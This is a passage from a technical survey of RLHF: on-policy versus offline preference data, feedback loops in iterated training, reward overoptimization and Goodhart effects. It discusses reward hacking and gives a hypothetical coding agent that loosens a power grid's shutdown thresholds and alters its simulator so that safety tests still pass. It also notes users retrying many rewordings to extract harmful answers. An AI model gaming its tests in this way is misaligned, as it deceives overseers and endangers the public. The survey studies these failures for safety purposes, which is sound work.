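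In general, reaching a distance of $\delta$ offline takes on the order of $C/\delta^2$ comparisons, where $C = C(R)$. On-policy training takes only about $\ln(1/\delta)$ rounds of roughly $C$ comparisons each. For $\delta = 0.01$, the factor multiplying $C$ is 10,000 offline and about 4.6 on-policy.

The total reduction is smaller than these factors suggest, because the last rounds still need enough comparisons for a precise estimate. Ignoring constants and smaller logarithms, on-policy training requires the larger of $C\ln(R/\delta)$ and $R^2/\delta^2$ comparisons. A coefficient of 1,000 implies that $R$ is at least 3.45, so the second term is about 119,000, compared with 10 million offline. On-policy training then needs about 84 times fewer comparisons. With a coefficient of one million, it needs about 1,500 times fewer. Under a slightly stronger assumption about $C(r)$, a developer can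 reduce the number further by using a large first batch, progressively smaller ones and a large final batch.

The theorem assumes that the known features can represent the target, that the target's responses vary in every feature direction, and that judgements follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards. It guarantees closeness to the KL-penalized target, which may have high regret if the penalty is heavy.

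### Tests of on-policy training

The same paper compares on-policy and offline DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using a policy of about a billion parameters and training judgements from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. The on-policy version collected new judgements in each of five rounds, while the offline version made five passes over the first round's data. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy version had a clearly higher win rate against the starting model than the offline version did, according to a separate judge, GPT-5 mini. The offline version stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass.

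For general chat, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with judgements from another reward model. The next table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2% |
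| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4% |

These gains are useful but much smaller than the theoretical savings in data, partly because the starting model already gives good answers fairly often.

REBEL, an on-policy method tested, improved to 43.8% over three rounds and then fell to 42.9% by the fifth. It measures its penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, so if the reward model stays fixed, $K$ rounds with penalty weight $\beta$ lead to the same policy as a single round with weight $\beta/K$. The effective penalty therefore weakens as training continues, even though $\beta$ stays the same. A modified version that corrects for this was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%.

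### Good responses that the policy never gives

On-policy training still depends on the base policy in its first round, because annotators can't judge a good response until the policy produces one. In the coverage argument, the first batch must therefore contain roughly $C$ comparisons, as it would offline.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this delay can be very long. In their example, a prompt has only two responses, and the base policy rarely gives the better one. Online DPO collects one comparison per round from its current policy. With a fixed probability, every policy it produces for about $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds is at least 1/8 below the best value on the penalized objective. With $\beta = 0.01$, this is about 134,000 rounds.

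They propose XPO, an algorithm that deliberately explores. It adds a term to the DPO objective that moves probability away from responses the base policy has already given, so the policy tries less familiar ones. With this term, the number of judgements XPO needs no longer depends on how well the base policy covers good responses. But Foster and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to optimize this objective efficiently, even for policies based on a weighted sum of features.

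Foster and colleagues avoid that difficulty by having only some of the model's responses judged. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, first draws many pairs from the base model and requests rewards only when a pair's features differ enough from those of earlier pairs. The number of judgements therefore depends mainly on the number of features. Their lower bound implies that the model must still generate at least about $C$ responses. This is worthwhile when $C$ is a million, because generating a response usually costs far less than asking a person to judge one, but it doesn't help if $C$ is too large for the model ever to generate a good response.

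A developer who can choose the responses directly doesn't have to wait for the policy to produce them. The paper on coverage improvement describes a design that takes half of each batch from a fixed set of prompts and responses, chosen to vary as much as possible in every feature direction. With this design, two rounds are enough, and the number of comparisons doesn't depend on $C$. However, the developer must know the relevant features and solve an optimization problem for each prompt.

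Choosing which comparisons to collect would help in the earlier example with two medicines, each worth 0.5 alone but 0 together. Suppose the developer writes answers that recommend both medicines and collects 200 comparisons between these and answers that recommend only one. A reward model that adds the benefits predicts that the answers recommending both will win about 124 comparisons, but they win only about 76. But the developer has to suspect a problem with the combination before knowing to collect these comparisons.

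Uncertainty estimates can also help choose which pairs of responses to have judged. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with judgements from a simulator based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each prompt, their algorithm sampled 16 responses and requested a judgement on the pair for which 100 versions of the reward model disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 judgements, it matched an offline method that used 200,000. Extrapolating, they expect a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at one million judgements. Because all the candidates come from the current policy, the method cannot select a good response that the policy never gives.

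### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied how overoptimization changes over four rounds of RLHF. In each round, they collected judgements on 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and optimized a policy with PPO. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. They repeated nearly every experiment with eight random seeds.

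In the first round, the gold score collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point, falling below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive score at similar distances. Training the reward model on all comparisons collected so far worked best, at least partly because this gave it four times as much data by the end as in the first round. But reward models trained only on the newest comparisons, with no more data than before, also prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that fresh judgements help for reasons other than quantity.

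The gains became small after three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every method. Combining old and new reward models, by averaging either their scores or their weights, did little better than using the latest one, although some combinations worked better with the larger reward models.

The starting point of each round also mattered, and restarting from the original model was the most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, partly because its responses had become less varied. Starting from a compromise between the two led to steady improvement on average, but could not rescue the runs that had overoptimized most. New preference data can therefore correct a reward model without fixing a policy already trained on its mistakes.

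### Feedback loops

Retraining can also go wrong because the policy determines which responses the next reward model learns from. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan find in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) that this failure is especially likely when the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward.

In the medicine example, suppose a reward model scores an answer only by how many medicines it recommends. Recommending neither medicine has a true reward of 0, the same as recommending both. At first, a third of the answers recommend neither, and only one in 1,000 recommends both. The first reward model therefore learns that more medicines are better, and 17% of the optimized policy's answers recommend both. Most of the informative new comparisons are between one medicine and two, so the next reward model learns that fewer are better. The policy then recommends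 neither medicine 98% of the time, and the third reward model learns again that more are better.

The table gives the policy's true reward, assuming that $\beta = 0.1$, that each round restarts from the reference policy, and that each batch is large enough to make sampling noise negligible. The starting value is 0.33.

| Round | Trained on newest comparisons | Trained on all comparisons |
|---|---|---|
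| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.47 |

All the judgements here follow the true rewards, but the policy trained on only the newest comparisons is worse than the reference policy in every second round. Keeping the old comparisons prevents this, because the reward model is then trained on the old and new comparisons together and learns only a small preference for more medicines.

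More general results also show that repeated training can be unstable. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that iterative preference training can, in some settings, oscillate indefinitely or collapse to a narrow range of responses. It also identifies settings that guarantee stability. According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), when iterative DPO uses each new policy as the next reference policy, errors from noisy judgements carry over into the next round and can grow.

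Gauthier and colleagues propose a correction for the policy's influence on later reward models. In a simplified form, it changes the score of each response by

$$-\gamma\,\big(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla \hat r(x,y)\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction and the last factor measures how strongly the response affects the reward model's parameters. Overrated responses lose reward and underrated ones gain it. Since the true reward is unknown, the practical version estimates the error from how much the scores changed between the last two reward models.

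In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, ordinary iterative training approached the best policy and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. The researchers also tested the method on a language model with a billion parameters, using 817 questions. A version that based the correction on the judge's own preferences won 63% of its non-tied comparisons with ordinary training. The practical version had a small advantage, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. They trained only the last layer of the reward model, so this test may have been unusually prone to the problem.

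Some declines are due at least partly to something simpler, the way the algorithm updates the policy. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then got much worse, even though they kept receiving new judgements. They prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, without changing how they collected judgements.

### Delays, costs and mistaken judges

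*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* notes that good preference data are expensive and slow to collect. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) takes a cheaper approach, giving more weight to old comparisons of responses that resemble the current policy's. But reweighting can't replace missing judgements. In the three-response example, C becomes about 424 times more common after the first optimization, so a single noisy judgement of C would have to count about 424 times. Another option is to use an AI judge, as in the experiments above, but its judgements may differ from people's.

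The policy also has to give bad responses before anyone can judge them. In the example, it gives C 42% of the time before the correction. The harm may be slight if only annotators see these responses, but if the judgements come from users of a released product, many users will receive C before the policy improves. A developer may accept that for dull answers but not for dangerous medical advice, so new judgements are a better safeguard when the developer can collect them before release.

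A more basic problem is that the judge may be wrong. The coverage improvement theorem assumes accurate judgements, and without them the policy converges to whatever the judge prefers. Suppose C is a persuasive but false answer, and annotators judge it as if its reward were 1.1. In the second round, C would win about 52% of its comparisons with B, as the reward model predicted. Further rounds would give excellent coverage, with thousands of judgements of C, but they would only estimate this mistaken preference more precisely. A policy optimized without a penalty would still have a true reward of 0.

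Such mistakes may become more common as AI systems improve. Asghari and colleagues expect some responses to become too complex for people to compare, and suggest that people could instead check an AI system's explanation of why one is better. Accurate judgements can also mislead, because they record which response is better but not why. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that training can therefore reinforce a bias that tends to accompany good answers, and that further rounds of RLHF did not reduce the bias without also lowering quality. To find such errors, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the judge's overall preference, such as whether a program runs correctly or a treatment works.

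## Whether optimization seeks out a reward model's errors

The proofs of the lower bounds use reward models chosen to make a learner fail, such as one that gives every response the same score. Critics can fairly call these models contrived, since the proofs don't show that training would ever produce one. The usual answer is that optimization favours high-scoring responses, including those that score highly because the reward model overrates them, so it doesn't encounter the model's errors at random. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that strong optimization therefore moves a policy towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. How much this lowers true reward depends on how large the errors can be and on whether overrated responses also tend to be worse.

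### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose the reference policy generates N equally good responses, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Best-of-N returns the response with the largest error. The chance that a single error exceeds $x$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$, so the largest of N errors is near the level where $N e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2} = 1$, which is

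$$x = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

The formula slightly overstates the average for finite N.

| Responses | $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ | Average overestimate of the winner, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

The winner's score is higher than its true reward, even though the reward model's errors average zero. But optimization has not lowered the true reward, because all the responses are equally good.

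If true reward also varies, independently of the errors, selection raises both. With a standard deviation of 1 for true reward and for error, the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses scores 4.6 on average, half from true reward and half from error. With a million responses, the average score is 6.9, and the true reward rises from 2.3 to 3.4.

Best-of-N makes rare errors more common, but by at most a factor of N, because it can return a given kind of response only if at least one of the N samples is of that kind. With 100 samples, responses that the reference policy gives once in a million attempts make up at most one in 10,000 answers.

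Randomizing the choice also limits the overestimate. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyses a randomized version of best-of-N. If the errors are normal with variance $\sigma^2$, the winner's average overestimate approaches $\sigma^2/\eta$ as N grows, where a larger $\eta$ means more randomness. Under ordinary best-of-N, it grows without limit.

### Errors with heavy tails

A normal distribution makes very large errors extremely unlikely. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues study heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$. If predicted reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policies have a predicted reward as high as we like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as we like (Theorems 1 and 3).

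To construct such a policy, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of responses that score above it to $c/t$. These responses add at least about $c$ to the average score, because $c/t \times t = c$. If $p_t$ is their original probability, the KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,p_t}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence falls to zero as $t$ increases.

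The next table uses $c = 10$ and a reference policy whose probability of a score above $x$ is $1/x^3$, so the average score is 1.5. The last column assumes that true rewards are normal with standard deviation 1, as in the average-case model of the earlier section, so the gain in true reward is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | Predicted reward | KL divergence | Largest possible true gain |
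|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The failure is a huge predicted gain with almost no gain in true reward. Despite the name, the policy in the last row is almost identical to the reference policy, and its true reward cannot fall by more than 0.02 either.

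KL does not reflect the change because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. In the last row, the highest-scoring responses become ten trillion times more likely, and the policy's coverage coefficient is about 100 million, so a χ² penalty would be very large. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes that capping the largest ratio also preserves some true gain when errors have heavy tails.

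The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty weight is more likely to increase both predicted reward and KL divergence, which could allow true reward to rise. They are more pessimistic about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed target.

They also model optimization as picking a random response from those that score above a threshold. If errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, the average true reward returns to its starting level as the threshold rises (Theorem 5). If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without bound (Theorem 6).

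For example, suppose true rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and compare two reward models. The first is exactly right about 99.9% of responses and overrates the rest by at least 1, and the chance of an overestimate above $x$ falls like $1/x^2$. The second makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 on every response. The table gives the average true reward of the responses selected using each model.

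| Threshold | Rare, heavy-tailed errors | Frequent, normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 5.1 |

The first reward model is much better under mild selection and much worse under strong selection. Even then, true reward doesn't fall below its starting value of 0, because errors that are independent of quality never favour worse responses.

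To see which case is more realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. For the larger reward model, scores on random tokens were less clear but still consistent with a light tail. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Outputting the best one 1% of the time would raise the predicted reward by less than 0.03 and the KL divergence by 13 nats. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

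Clipping the scores removes their heavy tail, but it can introduce a new error if the true reward is also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system that occasionally makes huge gains or losses, which it would learn to ignore if trained on clipped rewards.

### When overrated responses are also worse

If real errors have light tails, something else must explain the declines that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality, because the features that raise a score too much also make the response worse.

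Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependent errors. Suppose true reward and error are jointly normal with means of zero, variances $a$ and $b$, and covariance $c$. Among responses that score above a high threshold $m$, the average true reward is then about

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

The proof assumes $a > b$, which makes $a + c$ positive. The numerator is the covariance between the score and true reward, so a reward model whose scores correlate positively with true reward under the reference policy stays useful however strongly we select. The correlation still shrinks towards zero among the selected responses, so a developer who checked only those responses could wrongly conclude that optimization had stopped helping.

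More generally, stronger selection lowers true reward only if higher-scoring responses are worse on average over some range of scores. In the three-response example, the correlation between score and true reward is 0.78, but the highest-scoring response is the worst.

Optimization can favor responses that a reward model overestimates even when the model's average error is small. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) construct errors with a mean of zero and the same small variance at every level of quality, yet strong selection lowers the average true reward without limit. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, true rewards average 1, and large overestimates occur mainly on poor responses. With one choice of constants, responses that score above 20 have an average true reward of about 0.0025.

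Normally distributed errors can also do harm if their size depends on the response's quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model that scores very good and very bad responses correctly but makes large normal errors on middling ones. Middling responses then get almost all of the highest scores, so strong selection almost always picks them over the best responses.

All these results depend on the joint distribution of errors and quality, so they don't show that a decline in true reward is unavoidable. Even the theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) allows true reward to improve steadily as optimization gets stronger.

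### How quickly training reaches rare errors

Unlike best-of-N, policy-gradient methods such as PPO change the policy gradually, and each response affects an update in proportion to how often the policy gives it. In the simplest model that Shang and colleagues analyse, each response has its own parameter $\theta_y$, which changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - \hat J(\pi)\big).$$

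If we apply this without a penalty to the three-response example, the good response B reaches a probability of 90% after about 120 units of training time, for a true reward of 0.95. The overrated response C takes over only after roughly 50,000 units, because B starts out ten times more common and, once B dominates, C's score is only 0.1 above the policy's average. If B and C swapped their reference probabilities, C would reach 50% after about 90 units. Exact optimization ends at C in both cases, but a developer who stops training at a normal time would get mostly B in the first case and mostly C in the second.

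Shang and colleagues' general bound protects only short training runs. Suppose a reward model is wrong only about responses whose total initial probability is $q$, by at most $\Delta$. The policy stays within total variation distance $\epsilon$ of the one that the true reward would produce, up to time $T$, if

$$q \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}},$$

where $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector. When $B = 1$, each extra unit of time requires the errors to be about 22,000 times rarer.

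They also trained four language models with 13 reward models each to test which measures of accuracy predict the resulting improvement. Giving less weight to mistakes on improbable responses didn't consistently improve the predictions. Ignoring some mistakes on responses that scored below the policy's average usually did, but the correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4. A reward model's mistakes therefore vary widely in how much they matter, and developers can't yet reliably tell which ones optimization will exploit.

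### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Developers often find a bias after training, such as a preference for long answers, and adjust the reward model to remove it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that optimization can then exploit a related bias. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a standard reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. The table compares results without the penalty and with the heaviest penalty, averaged over four runs.

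| Measure | No length penalty | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have considered the correction a success. Training without the length penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both. It is less clear that optimization began exploiting a second bias in the reward model, because penalizing length also directly discourages qualifications. But the result shows that removing a known error can make the policy worse in a way nobody was measuring.

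Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developer knows the true reward of every test response (Theorem 3.9). In the proof, the test data and reward models stay the same, and only the reference policy changes, which changes the responses that optimization favours. A developer can tell the cases apart by measuring true reward and the other suspected biases on the optimized policies' own responses (Theorem 3.10). They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none for which all of this evidence was reported.

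### Qualities the reward model ignores

In these examples, the reward model misjudges particular responses. It could also leave out something people value. The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) that, under plausible conditions, optimizing such a proxy eventually makes things worse.

Neth starts from a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In this model, the state of the world has several features that compete for limited resources, and the proxy counts only some of them. Maximizing the proxy then pushes every ignored feature to its lowest possible level, because lowering it frees resources to raise a feature that the proxy counts. This reasoning doesn't require rare responses or unlucky errors.

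For example, suppose we value $x + y$ but the proxy is $x$ alone. Neither feature can be negative, and limited resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Optimizing the proxy gives $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, for a true value of 4.25. This is a loss if we started with 3 of each, for a true value of 6, but a gain if we started with 2 of each, for a true value of 4.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a condition called compactness to try to characterize when a decline occurs. Neth objects that the condition is too weak, because their theorem predicts a decline only if the ignored features can fall far enough. It is also too strong, because it excludes any true value with a lower limit, although proxies can fail in those cases too.

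Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some ignored feature is currently above its minimum, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If the condition holds, fully optimizing the proxy must make things worse than they were. This is the closest any argument here comes to showing that optimization must cause a decline, but it gets there largely by assuming that the states where optimization ends are worse than the present. The condition's advantage is that people can judge whether it holds in a particular case without writing down their complete values. A reward model that ignored accuracy in medical answers would probably meet it.

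The result also concerns only the long run, as Neth acknowledges, and a policy that stays near the reference may never reach it. Neth suggests "chill optimization", which means stopping when true value starts to fall and then looking for a better proxy. This requires noticing the fall, which is difficult if the ignored feature is hard to measure or the harm appears late.

### Competence as a source of catastrophe

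Marklund and colleagues make the stronger claim that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe. Their example is a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Random changes to the code would probably do little harm, but a highly competent agent could loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator so that the tests still passed. This would risk a massive blackout.

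They compare two baselines. One is the value $V_0$ of the best policy that anyone could choose without information about the environment or the true reward. The other is the average value $\bar V$ that a capable agent achieves when it optimizes a reward function containing no such information. A catastrophe is a value below some threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two. Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they are independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about. To avoid a catastrophe, the reward model must then contain at least

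$$\frac{1}{p}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big)$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation around $\bar V$, the KL divergence is between two coin tosses with these probabilities of heads, and $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The requirement is large when $p$ is small because the designer doesn't know in advance which good outcomes will be possible, and has to specify very many of them.

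The earlier example, in which 1% of outcomes are safe but ordinary behaviour is safe 95% of the time, also shows why competence can be harmful. Suppose a reward model approves every safe outcome and, by mistake, 1% of unsafe ones. An agent that picks at random from all the approved outcomes is safe only about half the time, which is much worse than ordinary behaviour. An agent restricted to the approved outcomes of ordinary behaviour is safe 99.95% of the time.

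These conditions partly resemble low coverage. In both cases, optimization leads to outcomes that ordinary behaviour rarely produces, and the learner can't generalize to them because rewards are independent. But in the two-world example, the rare response was equally likely to be better or worse than the common one, and one bit of information would have been enough to tell which. Marklund and colleagues assume that unfamiliar outcomes are nearly all bad and that the designer can't predict which will be attainable. Their theorem also covers only agents that fully maximize the reward model, while the minimax bounds cover every offline algorithm. The theorem therefore implies a decline, which the minimax bounds don't, but an agent could avoid it by following the uninformed policy.

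Limiting the agent by the right amount can do better than that. This is "Goldilocks' Law" (Theorem 3), the earlier result about KL penalties and reward models with very little information. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right strength or give the size of the improvement, so it supports a weaker claim than the "valuable outcomes" in the paper's summary.

Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce, but they acknowledge that developers usually stop training early and deploy systems with fixed weights, which don't explicitly optimize an objective during use. Whether such a system behaves like their fully capable agent is an open question.

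### Which standard suits which use

For ordinary assistance, average performance is usually the right standard. If a mistake wastes a few minutes of the user's time and the developer can correct it later, a policy that improves most answers is worth having even if someone can construct a reward function under which it fails. Minimax regret would be a poor guide because it gives an implausible failure as much weight as a likely one.

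The average is less useful when a single failure can do great harm. Suppose each answer brings a benefit of 0.1 and one in 10,000 causes a harm of size $H$. The answers do more good than harm on average only if $H$ is below about 1,000. An estimate of the failure rate that is wrong by a factor of ten can therefore reverse the decision, and ordinary tests can't easily measure such low rates. Neth adds that AI systems can operate on a planetary scale. A failure that occurs once in a million answers will occur about a thousand times in a billion answers.

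A worst-case standard can be restricted to a subset of reward functions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) considers only true rewards that have a given correlation with the reward model under the reference policy, and maximizes a lower bound on the true improvement, similar to the one that Laidlaw and colleagues derived. The protection depends on that correlation being correct.

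Developers can also limit harmful responses without knowing their rewards. If $Z$ is any set of responses, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\pi(Z) \le \sqrt{C^\pi\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(Z)}.$$

If the reference policy gives a dangerous kind of answer once in a million attempts, a policy with a coverage coefficient of 100 gives it at most 1% of the time. That may be far too often for medical advice. For rewards between 0 and 1, a χ² penalty with $\beta = 0.05$ prevents any answer from becoming more than 21 times as likely as under the reference policy, which lowers the maximum to about one in 48,000. High-stakes uses need this kind of limit on harm more than they need low regret, and the minimax lower bounds don't rule it out. The limit only helps if the reference policy itself gives dangerous answers very rarely.

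These limits average over prompts, so they don't protect against users who search for failures. Majka and El-Mhamdi note that their analysis leaves out such adversaries, whom AI systems will face in practice. If each rewording of a harmful request has an independent one in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, a user who tries 5,000 rewordings will succeed more than 99% of the time. The user's search selects for harmful answers even if training never favoured them, so the developer has to test against people or programs that search just as hard.
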